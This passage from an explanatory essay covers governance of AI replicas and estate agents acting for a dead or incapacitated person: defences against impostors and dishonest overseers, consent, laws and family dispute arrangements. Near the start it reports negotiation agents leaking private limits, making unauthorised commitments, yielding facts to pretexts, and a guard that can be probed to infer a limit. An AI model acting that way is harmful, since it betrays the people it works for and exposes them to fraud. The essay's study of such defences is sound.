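Defences helped with some failures. On one model, a software guard that blocked unauthorised commitments stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't check messages, so the agent disclosed as much as before. Stricter prompts reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. A better design might give Marta's limit only to the guard, so that the language model can't reveal it. The other side could still estimate the limit by making many offers and watching which ones the guard blocks, so the guard should also restrict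 how many offers the agent can try.

### Impostors

An impostor can fool the agent, for example by posing as Leo with a forged lease, or use the agent to fool the family. Morris described both as possibilities at SXSW. A criminal could take over a griefbot and use the family's trust in it to push them into bad financial decisions, or could ask the bot for the family details that unlock bank accounts.

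The second danger is a problem for griefbots because they are built to talk about the family. A good replica of Marta would tell anyone who asked about her first pet or the street where she grew up, which are common security questions. Agents built for business aren't much better at protecting private information. In Liu's negotiations, when the other side used a pretext to ask for a private fact or probed for the limit, the models revealed the information between 2% and 56% of the time.

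The safest approach is to separate the storyteller from the agent that handles money, so that neither can read the other's files. The family should also agree not to treat a request for money as genuine just because it comes in Marta's voice. They could confirm any request by phoning the executor on a number they already have.

### Defences when the overseer is the manipulator

Most defences assume that whoever runs them is honest. Marta might appoint Ana to oversee the agent, and Ana might later fall into debt.

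| Defence | What it can expose | What a dishonest overseer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sources | Forged or altered records | Choose which genuine records the agent gets |
| Logged changes to memory | Who added or removed a memory, and when | Add slanted memories openly and approve them |
| Two-person approval | A payment that only one person wants | Pick a second approver who signs anything |
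| Conflict-of-interest rules | Payments that benefit the approver | Benefit through a friend or a company |
| Test cases with known answers | Decisions that change to suit whoever is asking | Learn the cases beforehand, or never run them |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it lets anyone check that the signed text hasn't changed. If Marta signs her instructions and letters, nobody can forge new ones without her key. Her signatures wouldn't expose the son who handed over only 12 of the 40 letters, because all 12 would pass the check. Marta would also have to sign a list of all 40, so that the auditor could see that 28 were missing.

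A log of memory changes should record who supplied each memory. The auditor can then run the agent on a set of test cases with and without one person's memories. Suppose removing the son's memories changes eight decisions, all of which had favoured him. If his memories were as likely to count against him as for him, this would happen only about once in 256 times. That would be strong evidence that his memories are slanted, but not that he is dishonest, since people also honestly remember their own best moments. If Ana contributes memories and is the only auditor, nobody will test her contributions this way.

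Two approvers are better than one only if they judge independently. If each has a 70% chance of spotting an improper payment, together they have a 91% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If Ana is behind the payment, the chance falls to 70%, because only the other approver is trying to spot it. If the other approver is her husband, it could be close to zero. Marta should therefore name the second approver herself and say who chooses the successor.

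A conflict-of-interest rule would bar people from approving decisions that benefit them, and from supplying the only evidence for such decisions. It should also ban the provider from taking commissions on anything the agent buys. In a family, though, nearly everyone with useful knowledge stands to gain. If Ana has children at university, a strict rule would stop her from approving payment of their fees, even though she may be the only person who knows whether they are enrolled. She could supply the enrolment letter and a solicitor could approve the payment. The solicitor would charge a fee, but the agent could still use what Ana knows.

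The auditor can build test cases with known answers from the decisions Marta sealed while she was alive. To detect manipulation, the auditor should have different people make the same request. If the agent refuses to pay a stranger's debts but agrees when the son asks, and nothing in Marta's records supports the difference, the son has probably influenced it. The auditor should also keep pressing after a refusal, because most of the failures in the caregiver study came after the first reply.

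None of these measures works if one person controls all of them. Marta could have Ana approve payments and a solicitor hold the inventory, the sealed cases and an outside copy of the log, with neither able to dismiss the other. They could still collude, or the solicitor could neglect the checks. If the tests were due on a fixed date each year and the results went to every adult grandchild, the grandchildren could at least tell when nobody had run them.

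## Who may correct the agent or remove it

Suppose one of Marta's grandchildren learns that nobody ran this year's tests, or hears a replica of Marta say something false. Noticing the problem doesn't give the grandchild the power to fix it. Several people and institutions could claim that power.

| Who | Basis of the claim | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A person Marta named | She chose them | They may die, lose interest or have something to gain |
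| Executor | A legal duty to settle her estate | The job usually ends long before the agent's does |
| Healthcare proxy or guardian | Authority to decide for her while she can't | A proxy decides only about care, and both roles largely end at her death |
| Next of kin | They knew her, and often inherit from her | They may disagree with each other |
| Provider | It runs the software | It never knew her, and it answers to whoever pays |
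| Courts and regulators | Public authority to settle disputes and enforce the law | They are slow, and know the least about her |

If Marta is only ill or out of contact, her own word outranks all of these once she can give it.

If a dead or absent person named someone to decide for her, that delegate has the best claim over the agent's decisions, because naming the delegate was her own decision. But the claim covers only the job she had in mind. If she chose Ana to decide about a ventilator, she didn't necessarily want Ana to decide what an AI replica of her tells the grandchildren.

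Relatives have several claims that are easy to confuse. A son who remembers what his mother called him has good grounds for correcting a replica that gets it wrong. If the replica upsets him, he has good grounds for never hearing from it again. But neither his memory nor his distress gives him a reason to rewrite her instructions about money.

The provider has the most practical power and probably the weakest claim. A company that supplies the provider's model can also switch off a replica. Project December originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recount that OpenAI reportedly cut off the service's access for breaking its safety guidelines. Project December had to suspend operations for a time. OpenAI's 2023 policy required anyone simulating a real person to get that person's explicit consent or clearly label the result as simulated or parody, with an exception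 for historical public figures. The policy may well have been sensible, but OpenAI was enforcing a general rule and did not need any family to request the shutdown or agree to it.

### Donors, recipients and interactants

Calling everyone involved a "user" hides most of these conflicts. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska separate three roles. The *data donor* is the person whose data goes into the replica, whether or not they agreed. A *data recipient* holds that data after the donor dies, for example as old messages from the donor on the recipient's phone. The *interactant* is the person meant to talk to the replica. Bianca, who built the bot of her grandmother that recommended a delivery service, was both recipient and interactant. A sister who had the same messages but never opened the app would be only a recipient.

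Donors and interactants can want opposite things. In the Stay scenario, Rebecca is worn out by a bot of her dead father, Henry. She talks to a therapist and to her brother, then asks the company to deactivate it. The company refuses because Henry prepaid for twenty years, and suspending the bot would breach its contract with him. Henry was the only person with a contractual right to end the service, since the people it burdens never signed anything.

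Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's rule of *mutual consent* requires consent from both sides, so the interactant must agree before the service first makes contact. They also distinguish opting out, which ends one person's contact with the bot, from retiring the bot altogether. A company should retire a bot when the recipient who created it asks, or after a long period without use, much as Google deletes accounts left inactive for at least two years.

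Requiring mutual consent would have spared Henry's son, who never wanted to hear from the bot, all of its reminders. Its implications for Rebecca's request are less clear. Henry made the bot himself, and his grandchildren might want to keep talking to it, so Rebecca's right to stop listening doesn't obviously allow her to end their access.

Retiring inactive agents is a reasonable default for griefbots, but it would be a mistake for Marta's education fund. Her agent could have nothing to do for five years between one grandchild's graduation and the next one's first term.

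### What 93 services tell outsiders

A relative who wants to object to a replica will probably start with the company's website. Shi and DiFranzo checked what the public could learn about each of the 93 services in their audit. They read landing pages, help pages, terms, privacy policies, price lists and app-store entries, and rated the information "thin" if it was missing, vague, generic or dependent on who was asking.

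| Services with thin public information about | All (93) | Human afterlives and memorials (53) | Pets (17) | Persona and copying tools (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who consented or had authority | 82 | 51 | 17 | 14 |
| How to object | 82 | 49 | 15 | 18 |
| How to delete or export | 77 | 45 | 12 | 20 |
| Source grounding | 44 | 19 | 6 | 19 |

The sites explained how to create a replica much more clearly than how to challenge one. They showed customers how to upload photographs, choose a voice or begin an interview. For someone who objected to a replica, 52 services had only a general report form, 12 gave only an email address and 18 had no visible route. The other 11 described a clearer process for reporting impersonation or requesting removal. 53 services relied only on the uploader's own assertion that they were entitled to represent the person.

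Leaving a service was also difficult to plan, because only 15 services clearly explained how to export everything and 25 showed no way to export anything. If a family can delete a replica but can't export the recordings stored with it, they may have to keep a replica they dislike to keep the recordings of their father's voice.

One researcher did most of the coding, so there is no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed. The totals also include 24 static memorials, all of them thin on consent or authority, though a web page with a disputed photograph is less worrying than a replica that talks. Without these memorials, 58 of 69 services (84%) were thin on consent or authority, compared with 88% of the full set. Shi and DiFranzo separately removed the 20 services they were least confident about, and 64 of the remaining 73 (88%) were still thin on consent or authority.

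The more important limit is that the auditors opened no accounts and sent no objections. A company might have an excellent complaints process behind its login page, and the audit would still count it as thin. The results therefore show that most relatives couldn't find out beforehand what evidence to send, who would read it, or whether the replica would keep talking in the meantime, but not that companies ignore relatives. Public pages are a fair place to measure what a relative can learn, because a brother without an account can't see behind the login page either.

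The pet services are the clearest example of what happens when nobody has assigned authority. A dog can't consent to speaking after its death, and none of the 17 services explained what would happen if two people who had looked after it disagreed. In practice, whoever holds the account decides. The same will often be true for a dead person who left no instructions.

### What early consent settles

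Companies often check permission once, when somebody uploads the records. Shi and DiFranzo argue that this is too early to settle the matter. They propose *relational authority*, in which authority over a replica is spread among the person represented, the people who share the records, the provider and the audience. This authority changes when the replica starts saying new things, passes to somebody else or reaches a wider public. People should be able to trace who authorised what after each change. Four cases test how much the dead person's own consent can do.

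The writer James Vlahos made Dadbot after his father, John, learned that he was dying. They recorded about twelve hour-long interviews, and the transcripts filled roughly 200 pages. The software matched a user's message to stories, jokes and songs that Vlahos had arranged in advance, along with clips of his father's voice. Because John took part, it was clear that he had agreed to the project and where the material came from. When the archive had no answer, the bot tended to fail visibly rather than invent one.

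The son controls Dadbot because he built it. The public record doesn't show who inherits it or what would happen if another relative wanted a story removed. This arrangement seems harmless for a private family project, but it depends on the son remaining careful and on everyone trusting him.

Michael Bommer also helped make his own replica, after he was diagnosed with terminal cancer. He recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could synthesise his voice, and answered questions about his life and views. Unlike Dadbot, the replica can produce new answers. Eternos says it relies partly on outside language models. A German report said the replica would belong to his wife, who could decide whether to delete it.

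Bommer's consent was very clear, but it left more questions open than John Vlahos's did. He could approve the voice he heard, but not the answers a replacement model might give in that voice ten years later. Nor could he decide for his wife, who was unsure whether she would use the replica. Giving her the power to delete it is a good arrangement if the company honours it, because she can then refuse the replica without persuading anyone.

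Joshua Barbeau had no such permission when he used Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira. He supplied some of her old texts and Facebook messages and a short description, and the model wrote new messages in her style. The public record doesn't show that she agreed to this or whether her family approved. Barbeau could build the replica because he had her messages and knew her well. Knowing her made him unusually well placed to judge whether it sounded like her, but didn't entitle him to decide what she would now say. Still, a private conversation that nobody else reads is about the mildest case possible.

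In March 2024, somebody with no apparent connection to the Chinese singer and actor Qiao Renliang made a video in which Qiao, who had died years earlier, greeted his fans. Qiao's father said nobody had consulted the family and he wanted the video removed. According to later reports, it was taken down, but Shi and DiFranzo could not verify that every copy was gone or that anything prevented new ones.

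People could watch the video without an account, so asking the account holder for permission would not have protected the family. The father's complaint was about permission, so labeling the video "AI-generated" would not have resolved it. Even if he had given permission, the video would still have contained words his son never said.

So early consent can settle that a replica may exist and which records may go into it. In these cases it did not settle who takes over, what a new model may say, or who else has to hear it. A person could settle some of this in advance, as Marta did with her clauses, but can't consent for the people who will listen.

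Shi and DiFranzo propose *affected-party standing*, which would give people a claim to notification or review if the replica uses their data or shared records, if they have a family or estate role, or if they have been directly exposed to it. The provider would have to receive their objection, preserve the disputed material, state who authorised it and explain its decision. It could also choose a limited remedy, such as removing one photograph or pausing a voice while it checks the permission.

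None of these people gets an automatic veto, which is wise, because a veto would let even an estranged cousin delete a grandmother's replica. But if Marta's two children both have standing to object and want opposite things, relational authority explains why the provider has to listen to both and offers little help in choosing between them.

### What the law covers

American law on dead people's accounts gives priority to what the dead person chose. Most states have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model statute that applies to executors, trustees, court-appointed conservators and agents under a power of attorney. If Marta used a company's tool to say who should get access to her account, that choice comes first. Her will or another signed document comes next, and the company's terms of service apply only if she left neither.

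The contents of private messages get extra protection. Without Marta's consent, her executor can usually obtain a list of whom she emailed and when, but not the emails themselves. If she is incapacitated, a person holding her power of attorney needs express authority to read them. An executor can also ask a company to close her account.

The Act helps the executor find evidence about Marta's wishes, but gives no right to have a replica corrected. It also bars a fiduciary from using access to an account to impersonate its owner. An executor who obtained Marta's emails and fed them to a bot that signs itself "Marta" might be breaking that rule. Whether a clearly labelled replica counts as impersonation is uncertain.

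California and New York go further and give heirs rights over a dead person's voice and appearance. The California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, covers digital replicas in films, videos and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes one without the right holder's consent owes at least $10,000. The right lasts 70 years after death. New York State's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* sets a minimum of $2,000, and the right lasts 40 years after death.

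Both laws protect only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because of their death, which excludes most of the dead. New York's rule on digital replicas covers only people who acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. Marta was a teacher, so her children would probably have no claim in either state, however badly a company misrepresented her.

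Even a performer's family might not be able to stop a griefbot in New York. The state's law exempts a "representation of a deceased performer as themself", except in live music, and a bot that plays a dead actor as himself seems to qualify. California's exemption is narrower, as *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment* notes. It covers documentary, historical or biographical portrayals, and it doesn't apply if the maker intends to pass the work off as an authentic recording and succeeds.

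The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) also removed a defence that let the maker of a replica avoid liability by stating prominently in the credits that the heirs had not authorised it. A service that displays or sells works containing such replicas can now lose its protection if it leaves a replica up after a right holder's notice. The change took effect on 11 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *New York Legislation Requires Disclosure on AI Generated Performers in Advertising*.

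Both states treat these rights as property, which creates a problem when heirs disagree. In California, people holding more than half of the interest must act together, and in New York, if there is no will, they need at least 51%. Two children with equal shares can therefore block each other. If a Californian leaves a husband and two children but no will, the husband holds 50% and the children 25% each. He can act with the support of either child, but the children can't act without him, even together. The rule makes sense for licensing a film star's face, but it doesn't depend on which relative knew the person best or what the person would have wanted.

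The federal NO FAKES bill would extend protection to people who were never famous. *Publicity Rights Are Expanding* says it would grant all Americans a property right in their names, likenesses and voices. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes the version of 20 May 2026 as the bill's fourth appearance in about three years. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) announced on 18 June that the Senate Judiciary Committee had advanced the bill unanimously. In the 2025 version, the right lasted ten years after death, with extensions up to 70 years if the heirs kept using it publicly, so a similar rule would give most private families only ten years.

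In April 2026, China's internet regulator published draft rules on "digital virtual humans", virtual figures that simulate human appearance and have features such as a voice or personality. According to *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (Ma, 2026), providers would have to set up channels for complaints, answer them promptly and, where there are significant risks, suspend the service and deregister the virtual human. A provider that refused to fix a violation could be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered people's life or health. The definition would probably not cover a text-only agent with no face.

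On 7 September 2026, China's highest court issued guidelines that apply more widely. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that they prohibit using AI to create or distribute a recognisable replica of another person's face or voice without consent. A provider can be liable if it learns that its system has produced infringing content and doesn't act in time. Someone facing serious and irreversible harm can ask a court for an injunction.

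Neither Xinhua's report nor Ma's analysis mentions the dead, who can't give the consent that the guidelines require. China's Civil Code partly fills this gap by letting a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to that person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. Other close relatives can sue if no spouse, child or parent is alive. Qiao's father therefore had a legal basis for his complaint. A New York performer's father might lose a lawsuit over a similar video, because it would show the performer as himself.

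| Law | Status | The dead | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model act on digital assets | In force in most states, with variations | Covered | Access to accounts and records |
| California AB 1836 | In force | Covered for 70 years, if commercially valuable | Voice and likeness |
| New York section 50-f | In force, amended December 2025 | Covered for 40 years, if commercially valuable; replicas of performers only | Voice and likeness |
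| NO FAKES bill | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 | Covered in the 2025 version | Voice and likeness |
| China's digital-human rules | Draft of April 2026 | Relatives may have claims under the Civil Code | Virtual figures and their providers |
| China's court guidelines | Issued September 2026 | Relatives may have claims under the Civil Code | Replicas and other harmful AI content |

None of these laws sets a standard for an agent's decisions. If Marta's agent wrongly refuses to pay Leo's fees, Leo has to bring a complaint under trust or estate law against the human trustee or executor. Those older rules work reasonably well as long as such a person exists.

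The largest gap is for advice. Suppose a replica of Marta tells the grandchildren in writing, "I would want you to sell the house." It uses no voice or face, and it moves no money. If that isn't what Marta would have wanted, the laws in the table give nobody a right to have the replica corrected, although the grandchildren may well do what it says.

### A dispute over one sentence

Suppose that after Marta's death, Ana opens an account with a griefbot company and uploads her mother's letters. The replica has no access to the education fund. One day it tells the grandchildren, "I never forgave my son for gambling that money away."

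Ana thinks this is true and wants to leave it. Her brother says that Marta forgave him in hospital in her last week, and he wants the replica to say so. Marta's executor, a solicitor, wants the replica switched off until the estate is settled, in case someone quotes it in a fight over the will. The company replies that only the account holder can change anything, and it will delete the account if Ana asks.

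Each of them has a reasonable point but infers too much from it. Ana controls the account because she pays for it, but that isn't evidence that she is right about her mother. Her brother is the person most harmed by the sentence and the only witness to the hospital conversation, but he also has the most to gain from a correction. The executor is responsible for Marta's property, which normally includes the copyright in her unpublished letters, so he may be able to object to the company's use of them. But he can't use the digital-assets law to close the account, because it belongs to Ana, who is alive. The company's simple rule saves it from judging family quarrels, but only the company could pause the sentence this afternoon.

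It helps to separate what Marta wrote from what she felt. The executor has all 40 of her letters about her son, of which 30 are angry and 10 are forgiving. If the five most recent are all forgiving, the replica's "never" is wrong on the evidence, and the company should stop the replica from saying it, whatever Ana prefers. But the letters don't prove that the hospital conversation took place, so the replica shouldn't describe it as one of Marta's memories.

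If a grandchild asks, a faithfully corrected replica could answer that Marta wrote angrily about the gambling for years, that her last five letters were forgiving, and that her son remembers her forgiving him in person. It should give the dates and say that the last part comes from him. This correction would give neither sibling what they asked for. They could agree to it without establishing Marta's final feelings, although Ana might still refuse.

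While they argue, the company should stop the replica from repeating that claim, keep a copy of the conversation and the records behind it, and leave the rest of the replica running. Switching everything off, as the executor wants, would also take away the stories that nobody disputes. His worry about the will is a good reason to preserve the evidence, and perhaps to warn the family that the replica's words aren't testimony.

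The balance would be different if the agent that controls the money had decided that Marta forgave her son and was about to send him £5,000. Pausing a sentence does the family little harm, but a payment to a gambler may be impossible to recover. In that case, the trustee should stop the payment before examining the letters.

### A custodian, a majority or a guardian with an appeal

Marta could have avoided much of this by choosing in advance how her family would settle such disputes.

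| Arrangement | What happens to the sentence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A single custodian (Ana) | It stays | Her brother has nowhere to go |
| A majority of the children | The vote is tied, so it stays | The account holder wins by default |
| A majority of the children and the executor | The executor decides | He may never have known Marta well |
| A named guardian, with appeal to a court | The guardian reads the letters and corrects it | A court case costs far more than one sentence is worth |

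A single custodian can act quickly, costs little and is easy for a company to deal with. Most families with a private griefbot will probably need nothing more, as long as relatives who dislike the bot can ignore it. A single custodian works badly when that person is a party to the dispute, as Ana is here. The custodian could also manipulate the agent.

A majority vote can make up for one unreliable person. If each voter is right about what Marta would have wanted 68% of the time, the usual figure for surrogates, a majority of three independent voters would be right 76% of the time, and a majority of five would be right 81% of the time. Voting doesn't improve accuracy if the voters all make the same mistakes.

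Voting also measures the wrong thing in some disputes. If five grandchildren would like to hear that their grandmother forgave everyone, their votes show what would comfort them. Whether Marta wrote the letters is a question of evidence, so the judgment of one person who has read them should count for more than the votes of five people who haven't.

A named guardian with a court appeal combines someone Marta trusted with a way of correcting that person's mistakes. Suppose the guardian is also wrong 32% of the time. Relatives appeal half of the wrong decisions, and the court corrects three-quarters of those. They also appeal a fifth of the correct decisions, and the court mistakenly overturns a tenth of those. The share of wrong outcomes is then

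0.32 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.75) + 0.68 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.214

or about 21%, compared with 32% for the guardian alone and 24% for three independent voters. The appeal rates and the court's accuracy are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If going to court is so expensive that relatives appeal only one decision in ten, right or wrong, the figure rises to 30%, and the appeal hardly matters except as a threat.

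An appeal therefore suits disputes about houses and education funds better than disputes about wording. For smaller matters, Marta could name a cheaper reviewer, such as a mediator or a retired colleague, and leave the court for large payments and for removing the guardian. A court is better placed to decide whether the guardian read the relevant records, had a conflict of interest or ignored a clause. It shouldn't be asked to guess what Marta felt about her son.

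For an agent that controls money, the guardian with an appeal seems the best of these arrangements. The guardian shouldn't benefit from the decisions, and Marta should name at least two successors, since the agent may outlive the first. She also needs to put the arrangement in the provider's contract. Otherwise the provider may treat her guardian as Stay treated Rebecca and keep serving the customer who paid.

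The powers can be divided among different people. Any relative could be allowed to pause a claim about themselves for two weeks, and anyone could stop the replica from contacting them. Only the guardian would correct its records, by adding a dated note and leaving the original in place. Changing an instruction Marta signed should require a court, unless she gave the guardian that power.

Removal needs a stricter rule than correction because it may be irreversible. Marta could require the guardian to suspend the replica for six months before deleting it, so that every adult grandchild has notice and time to object. If she asked the guardian to delete it on a particular date, the guardian should do so without a vote. In either case, the family should get her letters and recordings back in a form they can open without the company's software.
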